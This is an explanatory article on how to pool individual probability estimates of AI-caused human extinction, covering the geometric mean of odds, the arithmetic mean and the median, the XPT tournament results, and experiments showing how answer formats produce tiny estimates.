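# Very small probability estimates of AI extinction and their effect on pooled forecasts

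## Small probabilities and the ways of averaging them

There are no past cases from which to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, so researchers ask a panel of specialists, practised forecasters or members of the public for their individual probabilities. They often combine the answers into a single probability, which forecasters call a pool. Answers of a few percent are common, but some people say one in ten thousand, one in a billion or zero.

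Suppose nine members of a ten-person panel put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the tenth puts it at one in a billion. The mean of their answers is 2.7% and the median is 3%. The geometric mean of odds, a method that many forecasters prefer, gives about 0.55%, so one person has cut the panel's estimate to less than a fifth of what the other nine said. Whether that is a merit or a fault of the method depends on the reason for the tenth answer. The tenth member may have a strong argument that the others lack, or may have meant "very unlikely" and entered an arbitrary tiny number.

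### Probability, odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base 10, one unit of log-odds is a factor of ten in the odds, which is also what "an order of magnitude" means. (Many papers use natural logarithms. That changes the size of the unit and leaves every pooled probability the same.)

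| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −1.28 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 0.01% (one in ten thousand) | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 to 999,999 | −6.00 |
| Zero | 0 | no finite value (minus infinity) |

When a probability is small, it nearly equals the odds, so its base-10 log-odds roughly give its order of magnitude. Going from 50% to 1% lowers the log-odds by about two units, as does going from 1% to 0.01%, although the first drop is 49 percentage points and the second is less than one. The scale also has no lower limit. One in a billion is at about −9, one in a trillion is at about −12, and a probability of zero has no finite value.

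### Three pools

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by their number. The median is the middle answer once the answers stand in order; when their number is even, it is the midpoint of the middle two. The geometric mean of odds averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability:

$$\log_{10}\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_{10}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

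Here *p*\* is the pooled forecast and *n* is the number of forecasts. Statisticians also call this method the logarithmic pool, and they call the arithmetic mean the linear pool.

The arithmetic mean of two forecasts, 10% and 0.1%, is 5.05%. The median is also 5.05%, because the median of two numbers is their midpoint. The geometric mean of odds gives a lower result. A forecast of 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and base-10 log-odds of −0.954, while 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999 and log-odds of −3.000. The average of the log-odds is −1.977, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 95 and a probability of 1.04%, about a fifth of the result from the other two methods.

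If a third forecaster answers 5%, the median and the arithmetic mean are no longer equal. The median is 5%, and it would stay there if the lowest answer fell from 0.1% to one in a billion. The arithmetic mean is 5.03%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.77%.

### Why forecasters average log-odds

A geometric mean is the natural average for numbers that differ by factors of ten, but with forecasts it should be taken of the odds rather than the probabilities, so that the pooled probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Suppose two people put the probability of extinction at 10% and 0.1%. The geometric mean of these is 1%, and the geometric mean of their probabilities of no extinction, 90% and 99.9%, is 94.8%, which makes a total of only 95.8%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log-odds, gives 1.04% and 98.96%. These add up to 100%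 because swapping an event for its opposite only changes the sign of the log-odds. Arithmetic means of the probabilities also add up to 100%, so this symmetry is not by itself a reason to abandon the arithmetic mean.

The stronger theoretical argument comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence. The rule multiplies a person's odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event is coming divided by its probability if the event is not. Suppose both forecasters learn something that is ten times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. The 10% rises to 52.6% and the 0.1% to 0.99%. Pooling the log-odds gives 9.5% whether the update comes before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean gives 26.8% if the update comes first and 34.7% if pooling does. The statistician Christian Genest showed in 1984 that the logarithmic pool gives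 the same result in either order, a property called external Bayesianity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) also presents a competing result. Weighted arithmetic means lack external Bayesianity, but they are the only pools that both preserve unanimous agreement and make the pooled probability of an outcome depend solely on the probabilities the panel gave to that outcome.

A fair objection to the test is that the forecaster who said 10% thought the new evidence more likely than the forecaster who said 0.1% did, and so perhaps deserves more weight once it appears. If the weights in the arithmetic mean change in proportion to the probability each forecaster gave the evidence, averaging before or after updating gives the same result, 34.7%. External Bayesianity is therefore a reason to prefer log-odds only if the weights are meant to stay fixed.

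Log-odds also measure strength of evidence. Neyman explains that if the panel members all start from the same probability, averaging their log-odds gives the view of a hypothetical person whose evidence has the panel's average strength. Whether to average the evidence or add it up depends on how much of it the members share, which he illustrates with a coin of unknown bias. Two people each see one flip land heads, and each gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. The right pool is 2/3 if they watched the same flip but 3/4 if they watched different ones, and the arithmetic mean and the logarithmic pool give 2/3 in both cases. Some forecasters correct for this by pushing the pool further from the starting probability, which is called extremizing.

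The right formula depends on how the reports came about. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when several formulas are exact. The arithmetic mean is exact when one of several alternatives is correct, such as one of two models, and nobody knows which. Multiplying the odds is exact when two people both start from a probability of 50% and have independent evidence; any other shared starting point requires a correction. Averaging the log-odds is exact when both reports repeat the same evidence. Real panels fit none of these conditions cleanly, because their members share some evidence and hold some privately.

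The practical argument for the logarithmic pool came from scoring rules. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so it distinguishes sharply between 1% and 0.01%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a correspondence between scoring rules and pools that pairs this score with the logarithmic pool. For example, someone who would otherwise toss a coin to choose which of the two forecasts above to copy can report 1.04% instead, and will beat the coin toss's average score by 0.0185 points whether or not the event happens. No other number guarantees as large an improvement. The arithmetic mean is paired in the same way with the Brier score, which uses squared error. Neyman reports that the logarithmic pool has typically beaten the arithmetic mean on real forecasts, but *Agentic Forecasting with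 Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pooled repeated forecasts from an AI system, found no consistent advantage.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Much of the evidence on tiny estimates of AI extinction comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022. According to Williams, in the institute's account of the biological questions, the 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments). They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants also wrote out their reasons and argued with one another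 in teams, but neither group changed the other's views much.

For 2100, the median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. For 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million. At least half of them therefore gave an answer at or below −6 on the log-odds scale, so very small numbers came from more than one or two people. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they used reciprocal scoring for the later dates, in which participants earn credit for predicting what other participants will say.

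### Two views of a tiny estimate

On one view, a tiny estimate reflects knowledge that pooling should preserve. In Neyman's example, a monster hides under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed 0.04% and the others 49.98% each. A second person does the same with the second bed. Everything they learned is in those two low estimates, which together imply that the monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The arithmetic mean loses most of this information and leaves the third bed at 49.98%. Taking the geometric mean for each bed, then rescaling so that the three add up to 100%, gives the third bed about 94.6%.

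A forecaster with a good argument against extinction could be in the same position. XPT teams argued, for instance, that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little incentive to spend the resources needed to kill them. If such an argument justifies an estimate of 0.01% where a weaker one would justify 0.1%, the pooled forecast ought to reflect the difference. When pooled with a forecast of 10%, the lower estimate reduces the geometric mean of odds from 1.04% to 0.33%, but the arithmetic mean only from 5.05% to 5.005%. Hadshar reports that participants with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of extinction, among both experts and superforecasters, so the low estimates did not come mainly from people who misjudged the panel's views. This is weak support for those estimates, because predicting what colleagues will say is a different skill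 from predicting what will happen by the end of the century, and the superforecasters' advantage over the experts lay in predicting one another.

On the other view, a tiny estimate is largely a product of the question format. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that some people want to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and that they give wildly different numbers for this same opinion depending on whether they are asked for a percentage or for odds. The reader was responding to a survey of the public in which asking for odds had lowered estimates by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, since most of the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.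 The reader answered that even an effect half as large on the log scale, or three orders of magnitude, would change the estimates drastically.

The theoretical case for averaging log-odds assumes that people report the probabilities they reached by weighing evidence. That assumption fails if some people write one in a billion to mean only "hardly at all". Taken literally, moving from 1% to one in a billion requires evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of ten million. The formula counts that full shift even when the person has seen no such evidence. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes the logarithmic pool as both externally Bayesian and sensitive to probabilities near zero.

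A panel may well include some people whose tiny estimates reflect knowledge and others whose tiny estimates come from the answer format, and their answers can look identical. If the estimates reflect knowledge, they should stay roughly the same when the wording or answer format changes, and events that people call one in a million should turn out to be about that rare. If the format produces them, they should move by orders of magnitude when it changes, and events given tiny probabilities should happen far more often than stated.

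## How one tiny forecast moves a geometric mean of odds

In a panel of *n* equally weighted forecasters, each person's log-odds supply 1/*n* of the pooled log-odds. If one person divides their odds by ten and nobody else changes their answer, that person's log-odds fall by one unit and the pooled log-odds fall by 1/*n*. In terms of odds:

$$\text{new pooled odds} = \frac{\text{old pooled odds}}{10^{1/n}}$$

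When one forecaster cuts their odds tenfold, the pooled odds fall by a factor of about 3.16 in a panel of two, 1.26 in a panel of ten and 1.02 in a panel of a hundred. This factor doesn't depend on the forecaster's starting odds. In a ten-person panel, going from one in a hundred to one in a thousand lowers the pooled odds by about a fifth, and so does going from one in a billion to one in ten billion. One member can therefore push the pooled odds as close to zero as they like by continuing to lower their own forecast.

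Suppose nine people answer 5% and the tenth gives a range of lower answers:

| Tenth forecast | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 5% |
| One in a million | 1.7% | 4.5% | 5% |
| One in a trillion | 0.44% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Zero | 0 | 4.5% | 5% |

For the one-in-a-million row, nine log-odds of −1.279 and one of −6 add up to −17.51. Their mean is −1.751, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 56, or 1.7%. The arithmetic mean cannot fall below 4.5%, because lowering the tenth person's forecast from 5% to zero removes only half a percentage point. The median stays at 5% because the two middle answers are both 5%.

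The pool is most sensitive to the smallest number in it. If the tenth person goes from one in a million to two in a million, the geometric mean of odds rises from 1.74% to 1.87%. Few people could explain why they had written one in a million rather than two in a million, but one of the other nine would have to go from 5% to 9.5% to move the pool as much.

One person's influence on the pooled forecast shrinks quickly as the panel grows. To halve the pooled odds, one member of a ten-person panel must divide their own odds by about a thousand, and one member of a hundred-person panel must divide theirs by about 10<sup>30</sup>. A group that makes up a fixed share of the panel keeps its influence at any panel size. If a tenth of the panel answers one in a million and the rest answer 5%, the pool is 1.7% whether the panel has ten members or a thousand. If half the panel answers one in a million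 instead, the pool is 0.023%. A share that large is plausible, since at least half of the XPT's superforecasters answered one in a million or less for 2030.

### Zero as a veto

A forecast of zero has no finite log-odds, but the geometric mean can also be computed as the *n*th root of the product of the odds, which is zero if any forecast is zero. Unequal weights don't prevent this, because the weighted version of the pool, which *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* sets out, raises each forecast to the power of its weight, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A forecaster with a thousandth of the total weight can therefore set the pool to zero.

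*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986), a survey of pooling methods, describes such zeros as vetoes. Some writers call this "zero preservation", but *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) uses that term for a weaker requirement, that the pool must give an event zero if every member does. The arithmetic mean meets that requirement without giving anyone a veto. *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012) uses the term "0/1 forcing property", because a single answer of 100% forces the pool to 100% in the same way. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the formula multiplies zero by infinity and the result is undefined, which the paper calls a deadlock.

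A forecast of zero lowers a geometric mean of odds far more than any other number a person might write. If nine people forecast 5% and the tenth forecasts zero, the pooled forecast is zero. For the pool to fall to one in a million instead, the tenth forecast would have to be about one in 3 × 10<sup>48</sup>.

Most of the literature treats the veto as a defect, but Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, argue that it is an advantage in some conditions. They assume that everyone starts with the same probabilities, none of them zero, and then privately learns something true. Anyone who then assigns zero to a possibility has learned a fact that rules it out, so the group should rule it out too.

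A die roll shows the advantage. Suppose one person learns that the number is even, and gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of one third each. Another learns that it is greater than 3, and gives 4, 5 and 6 one third each. Together they know that it is 4 or 6, with equal chances. The geometric mean gives the same result once it is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The arithmetic mean still gives one sixth each to 2 and 5, which one of the two people knows to be wrong. Allard and colleagues mention that geologists find this property of the geometric mean convenient when they reproduce the order in which sediments settled.

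Forecasts of human extinction do not meet the central assumption. A person can have good reasons to think extinction from AI very unlikely, but nobody has made an observation that rules it out, as learning that a number is even rules out 5. Baccelli and Stewart mention a rule against assigning zero probability in such cases, which Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell. A weaker form of their argument does apply to answers just above zero. A very low number should have a large effect on the pool if it is based on true and relevant information.

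### Low answers have further to go

Log-odds have no limit in either direction, so a sufficiently high forecast can move the pooled forecast as far as a low one. The imbalance on extinction questions arises because the panel's forecasts are centred on a low probability. If the centre is near 1%, a forecast of 50% is about two orders of magnitude above it in odds, and 99% is about four above, while one in a trillion is about ten below. To be ten above, a forecaster would have to put the chance of *avoiding* extinction at about one in a hundred million, but someone who is nearly sure of extinction is more likely to say 95% or 99%.

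If nine people say 1% and the tenth says 50%, the geometric mean of odds is 1.6%. It is 2.5% if the tenth says 99%, and 0.10% if the tenth says one in a trillion. Offsetting that one low answer takes about five answers of 50%.

The arithmetic mean is instead moved more by a very high forecast than by a very low one. In the same three cases it is 5.9%, 10.8% and 0.9%, so a lone pessimist can multiply it by more than ten, while a lone optimist can reduce it by only a tenth. When most forecasts are near 50%, as they might be for a close election, careless answers can fall equally far on either side and partly cancel under both formulas. They cancel less easily when most of the panel considers the event rare, and the choice of formula then largely determines whether careless optimists or careless pessimists have more influence.

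### Weighting by reliability

The case against averaging log-odds centers on careless forecasts. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that an unreliable source can have an arbitrarily large effect on an average of log-odds, but can't move an average of many probabilities very far, because each probability lies between 0 and 1.

The standard statistical treatment of unreliable measurements makes the objection more exact. Suppose that the evidence supports some particular value of the log-odds, that every member of the panel is trying to report it, and that each misses by a random error. The errors are independent and average out to zero, and person *i*'s error has variance σ<sub>i</sub>². If person *i* has weight *w*<sub>i</sub> and the weights add up to 1, the pooled log-odds have an error variance of

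$$\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2$$

At the best set of weights, moving a little weight from one person to another must leave this sum unchanged, which requires *w*<sub>i</sub>σ<sub>i</sub>² to be the same for everyone. Each weight is therefore proportional to the inverse of that person's error variance:

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

Equal weights are best only if everyone is equally reliable. If errors in log-odds grow as the stated probability shrinks, equal weights give the noisiest answers too much say. (Experiments on question wording and the record of very small forecasts both bear on whether errors do grow in this way.)

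In the panel with nine answers of 5% and one of one in a million, the nine might have a typical error (standard deviation) of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three, and the tenth a typical error of two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. The inverse variances would then be 4 for each of the nine and 0.25 for the tenth, so the tenth answer's weight should be 0.25/36.25, or 0.7%, instead of 10%. This raises the pooled forecast from 1.7% to 4.7%.

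Under equal weights, the tenth answer in this example accounts for 64% of the pool's error variance, and the pool's typical error is 0.25 orders of magnitude. Discarding the tenth answer would reduce that error to 0.167, and the best weights would reduce it only slightly further, to 0.166. In a ten-person panel, including someone at equal weight makes the pool worse than leaving them out once their typical error is about 1.45 times that of the others, a much smaller gap than in this example.

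The same formula can also favour the low answer. If the tenth person is the most reliable member, with a typical error of only a quarter of an order of magnitude, they should have more weight than anyone else:

| Typical error of the tenth person (orders of magnitude) | Best weight for the tenth person | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31% | 0.19% |
| 0.5 (same as the others) | 10% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 4.7% |

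Changing only the weights on the ten forecasts can move the pooled forecast by a factor of 25. An equally weighted geometric mean assumes that a person who says one in a million is exactly as reliable, on the log scale, as a person who says 5%.

The correction formula assumes that the analyst knows each person's reliability from something other than their answer. If the analyst instead assumes that low answers are noisy, the weights favour people whose errors happened to be upward, and the panel can no longer discover that a risk is very small. Suppose the evidence supports one in ten thousand, and two equally reliable people miss it by two orders of magnitude in opposite directions, answering one in a million and about 1%. Equal weights recover one in ten thousand. If the analyst assumes a typical error of two orders of magnitude for the low answer and half an order for the high one, the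 pooled estimate is 0.58%, nearly sixty times too high.

### The case for counting a tiny forecast

Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default pool, illustrates its advantage with the forecasts pooled earlier, 10% with either 0.1% or 0.01%. In his example, the 10% comes from an uncertain outsider and the lower number from an insider with privileged information. The geometric mean of odds reflects the strength of the insider's evidence, giving 1.04% when the insider says 0.1% and 0.33% when the insider says 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases, and would be 5% even if the insider were certain that the event would not happen.

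If the insider knows everything the outsider knows and more, the right pooled forecast is the insider's own number, and equal weighting gives the tiny forecast too little influence. The geometric mean of odds is then too high by a factor of 10 or 33, and the arithmetic mean by a factor of 50 or 500.

The example works because the insider is calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 0.1% happen one time in a thousand. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* explicitly assumes that forecasters are calibrated. A forecast of 0.1% from such a person is strong evidence against the event, while 50% from somebody else is evidence neither way, so a pooled forecast of about 3% (the geometric result) is sensible and 25% (the arithmetic one) is not.

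The paper also shows what goes wrong without calibration. Suppose one person says one in a trillion, another says 50%, and the event happens. Their equally weighted pool is one in a million. On the logarithmic score, with base-10 logarithms, the pool's penalty is 6, against 0.3 for the person who said 50%, and it would be even larger if the first person had given a lower probability. No method of learning weights from past performance is guaranteed to recover from losses of unlimited size. The guarantee that the paper proves for calibrated forecasters still holds under some miscalibration, as long as nobody understates the probability of an outcome by more than a fixed factor. This condition is fairly generous, since the factor could be ten or a hundred, but people who use one in a million and one in a trillion interchangeably for "hardly at all" would still violate it.

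A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* built a model in which extreme forecasts do carry more information. The probability of an event starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives, until the outcome is settled. Each forecaster checks once, at a random moment, and reports the current probability. Nobody knows who checked last, but forecasts far from 50% tend to come from people who checked later, after more news had arrived. In the reader's simulations, averaging log-odds outperformed averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and its advantage grew as the news became more volatile. The essayist first objected that the simulated forecasters were overconfident, but withdrew the objection after finding that it rested on a misreading.

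This result depends on the starting point of 50%. Evidence moves people away from where they began, so an extreme forecast suggests a lot of evidence only if the forecaster began somewhere moderate. The essay itself gives an example of an extreme forecast that needs no special evidence, in which two experts predict a sequence of twenty coin flips. One claims no special knowledge and treats every sequence as equally likely, which gives each a probability of about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence, and so claims to know something remarkable about the coin, even though 10% is the less extreme forecast. For that sequence, the geometric mean of odds is about one in 3,000 and the arithmetic mean is 5%.

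Either description could fit a panel on extinction. A forecaster who starts near 10%, because other panel members do, and then finds a strong argument that some people would survive has evidence for a much lower number. Another forecaster may start from the view that extinction is roughly a one-in-a-million event, see no reason to change it, and give the same low number without any evidence about AI, in which case the panel member at 10% is the one claiming to have evidence.

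### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

These arguments came up in a dispute over one widely read estimate, from Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey concerned a catastrophe in which an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity, which is broader than extinction. Bates used a six-step model adapted from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which the catastrophe happens only if every step does, and asked respondents for the probability of each step.

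Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. Bates instead generated 5,000 artificial forecasts, each combining one randomly chosen answer for every step, and took the geometric mean of their odds, which gave 1.6%. Much of the drop comes from multiplying the steps. If four steps are at 60% and one is at 10%, the product is about 1%, even if the last step is at 100%. Respondents who gave no tiny answers could therefore still produce very small artificial forecasts, which pulled the geometric mean down as very small forecasts usually do.

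The essay won a third prize in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and readers argued about its method in the comments on Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, objected that if a single respondent had said 0%, the whole model would have given 0%, which he thought clearly wrong. Zach Stein-Perlman agreed, called the geometric mean of odds irrelevant for this purpose, and said the headline figure should have been the arithmetic mean of the same artificial forecasts, 9.7%.

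Sanders was right that a single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero. If one of the 42 respondents had answered 0% on one step, about 120 of the 5,000 artificial forecasts would have been zero. This could not happen in the essay because Bates had changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, on the grounds that respondents must have meant "almost certain". Sanders's objection was a reason to distrust the method in general, but it did not explain the 1.6%.

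Sevilla replied that the choice of average was not the essay's main fault. He thought the mistake was to treat the steps as independent, since someone who is optimistic about one step is likely to be optimistic about the others. Drawing each step from a different person breaks up those consistent views. Bates should have worked out each respondent's overall probability first and then taken the geometric mean of the odds. Both corrections can be applied to the survey:

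| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Steps mixed across respondents | 1.6% | about 9.7% |
| Each respondent's own steps multiplied | about 2.3% | about 17.3% |

Sevilla's correction raises the headline figure from 1.6% to 2.3%, and Stein-Perlman's raises it to 9.7%. The choice of average therefore mattered much more in this survey than the independence assumption, even if the assumption was the worse error in principle.

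Sevilla answered the point about collapse by saying that the arithmetic mean has an equal and opposite weakness. In a panel of ten, it can't fall below a tenth of any one person's answer, whatever the other nine believe. If nine people say one in a million and one says 50%, the arithmetic mean is 5%, which is 50,000 times the estimate the other nine gave. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 250,000.

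This is a fair reply, but the two distortions matter for different purposes. The lone pessimist moves the arithmetic mean by a large factor but by only five percentage points, and no single answer in a ten-person panel can move it by more than ten. Percentage points are the relevant measure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected harm from a catastrophe is proportional to its probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* similarly argues that when the stakes are high, a decision-maker should care more about the chance that the person with the higher estimate has good reasons for it than about the chance that the other person has good reasons for going from very low to extremely low. The factor matters for getting a good logarithmic score, and there an error of 50,000 times is serious.

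Sevilla also thought it safe to ignore anyone who answers zero, since they are not taking the question seriously. This keeps the pool from collapsing to zero, but it treats very similar answers differently. In the panel with nine answers of 5%, a tenth answer of zero is dropped and the pool stays at 5%, whereas a tenth answer of one in a trillion lowers it to 0.44%. It is hard to see why someone who says one in a trillion should be treated as much better informed than someone who says zero. For those still worried about dissenters, Sevilla suggested winsorizing.

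His last argument was that the geometric mean of odds has performed best on real forecasts of complex events, and that nobody had given a clear reason to treat AI differently. One reason is that some forecasts of AI extinction are extremely small. One of the main comparisons behind his claim used about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site that recorded forecasts there only between 1% and 99%, so two forecasters' odds could differ by at most about four orders of magnitude. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median on those questions, but the comparison could not test how it behaves when somebody answers one in a billion.

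### When an extreme answer signals knowledge

Two stories from the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* show what the sides disagree about. In one, ten people estimate the chance of winning a lottery with randomly picked numbers. Nine say one in a hundred million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is 1%, which would make the ticket a very good bet. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million, which is much closer to the truth.

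In the other example, ten people estimate the chance that a particular person will, within a year, catch a virus containing a given genetic sequence. Nine work out from the sequence's length how rarely it would turn up by chance, and say one in a hundred million. The tenth looks the sequence up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Here the arithmetic mean is too low by a factor of ten, and the geometric mean of odds is too low by a factor of about two million.

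The ten numbers are the same in the lottery and virus stories. In the lottery, the people with tiny answers understand the question and the tenth person does not, while with the virus only the tenth person understands it. A tiny estimate of extinction should have its large influence on the pooled forecast if the forecaster knows something the rest of the panel does not. Judging whether they do requires evidence other than the size of the estimate.

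## Experiments on wording, answer formats and examples

The form of a question can produce tiny estimates of extinction risk. The most striking evidence comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT, in which the median answers fell by almost six orders of magnitude.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates to compare the public with the tournament's participants. In the first survey, respondents answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed respondents from the same sample ten examples of events with known probabilities. The examples included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents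 then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

(People often call the "1 in X" format "odds", although 1 in 15 million is a probability.)

Between the first survey and the follow-up, the median estimates for AI and for all causes both fell by a factor of more than half a million, but the AI median only went from 40% to 50% of the all-causes median. Medians are only a rough guide to how individuals compare the two risks, but respondents appear to have had some sense of AI's share of the total risk and hardly any of how large that total is. Answers about which of two risks is larger may therefore deserve much more trust than estimates of the size of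 each.

The median answer of 1 in 15 million is hard to defend as an estimate for all causes together. The examples gave people something to compare extinction with, but that doesn't show that the lower answers are more accurate. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a chance of extinction of about 1 in 13,000 over the 77 or so years to 2100. At 1 in 15 million over the same period, a species would last more than a billion years. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk could be well below 1 in 13,000. But few respondents can have had in mind an argument for making it more than a thousand times lower, even before adding the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI. The median answer is also just below the probability of the newborn becoming president, which would be expected if people simply placed extinction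 near the bottom of the list they had just read.

Suppose the answer format moved one member of a ten-person panel from 2% to 1 in 30 million, while the other nine stayed at 2%. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 2% to 0.54%, and the median would not move. If the format shifts the whole panel, however, every pooled estimate shifts too. The large drops in the public survey were drops in medians.

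### Separating the format from the examples

The institute changed both the answer format and the examples at once, and readers of its announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One thought that a list of very rare events would have the larger effect. Another expected the difference to persist with hardly any examples, because people hear "one in a million" in discussions of lotteries and percentages in discussions of elections. That reader also said that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low while the equivalent 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high.

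An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to one of four versions of the question. The institute's two surveys supply only two of the four results:

| | No rare examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% for AI | No data |
| "1 in X" | No data | 1 in 30 million for AI |

If the answer format alone explains the difference, people who answer in "1 in X" without the examples should still say about 1 in 30 million, and people who see the examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) should stay near 2%. If the examples alone explain it, these results should be reversed. The two might also reinforce each other, since 0.00001% is harder to take in than 1 in 10 million. One reader suggested another version that keeps "1 in X" but uses common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident over a lifetime (1 in 100). If answers rose towards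 those examples, that would be good evidence of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number people have just seen.

Random assignment would also remove the effect of question order. The respondents had already answered in percentages when the institute showed them a list of rare events, and some may have taken the list as a hint that their first answers were too high.

Older experiments changed one thing at a time. In 1983 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor varied the format in which people estimated how deadly various diseases and accidents were. Some people estimated how many die out of every 100,000 who catch influenza, and their average answer was about 390. Others estimated how many people survive influenza for each one who dies, which is close to asking for "1 in X", and their answers were equivalent to about 26 deaths per 100,000. The true figure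 was about 1. For cancer, the same change lowered the average from about 10,900 to about 160, when the true figure was about 37,500. Asking for survivors per death therefore lowered the influenza estimate by a factor of 15, bringing it closer to the truth, and the cancer estimate by a factor of nearly 70, taking it much further from the truth.

An example can change people's estimates even when it is accurate and concerns a different hazard. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They told some participants that motor vehicle accidents kill about 50,000 people a year and told others that electrocution kills about 1,000. Both figures were roughly right, but the participants given the larger one gave estimates for the other causes that were typically several times higher.

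The same participants overestimated rare causes of death, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones, such as stroke and diabetes. Part of this pattern may come from guesswork, because people who are unsure of a frequency tend to choose a number in the middle of the range they have in mind. Whatever the cause, the pattern is a reason to suspect that the public's 2% estimate for AI is too high, but it does not show that 1 in 30 million is right.

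Neither the format nor the anchor changed answers by anywhere near six orders of magnitude in these experiments. But the participants were estimating deaths from familiar causes, and they knew at least that cancer kills many more people than botulism. Most people have no comparable knowledge of extinction to constrain their answers. In the institute's follow-up, the format and examples could also have multiplied each other's effects.

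### Scales with more room for small answers

Researchers can also shift an answer by changing the options on a scale. Paul Slovic and John Monahan showed this in 1995 with descriptions of psychiatric patients. Participants judged the probability that each patient would harm someone, whether the patient was dangerous, and whether to impose treatment. Their probabilities were consistent with their other judgments, and they gave higher probabilities to patients they considered more dangerous. But the probabilities depended strongly on the response scale, and Slovic and Monahan concluded that people did not have a consistent numerical probability in mind.

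In 2000 the two researchers and Donald MacGregor repeated the test on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who read summaries of real cases and judged the chance that each patient would be violent within six months of discharge. The clinicians gave lower probabilities when the scale made finer distinctions among small probabilities. Teaching them how to make such judgments did not remove the effect, and neither did asking for frequencies, such as 10 out of 100, instead of probabilities.

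Clinicians gave lower numbers on frequency scales, but a given number alarmed them more when it was a frequency. Among those who read that 20 out of every 100 patients like a certain Mr Jones would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge him. Among those who read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. Slovic and colleagues attributed the difference to the frightening images that frequencies bring to mind, since "20 out of 100" suggests twenty violent people.

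Lower estimates in the "1 in X" format fit the idea that 1 in 1,000 sounds worse than 0.1%. People who give a lower number in this format may be no less worried, and may only need a smaller number to express the same worry.

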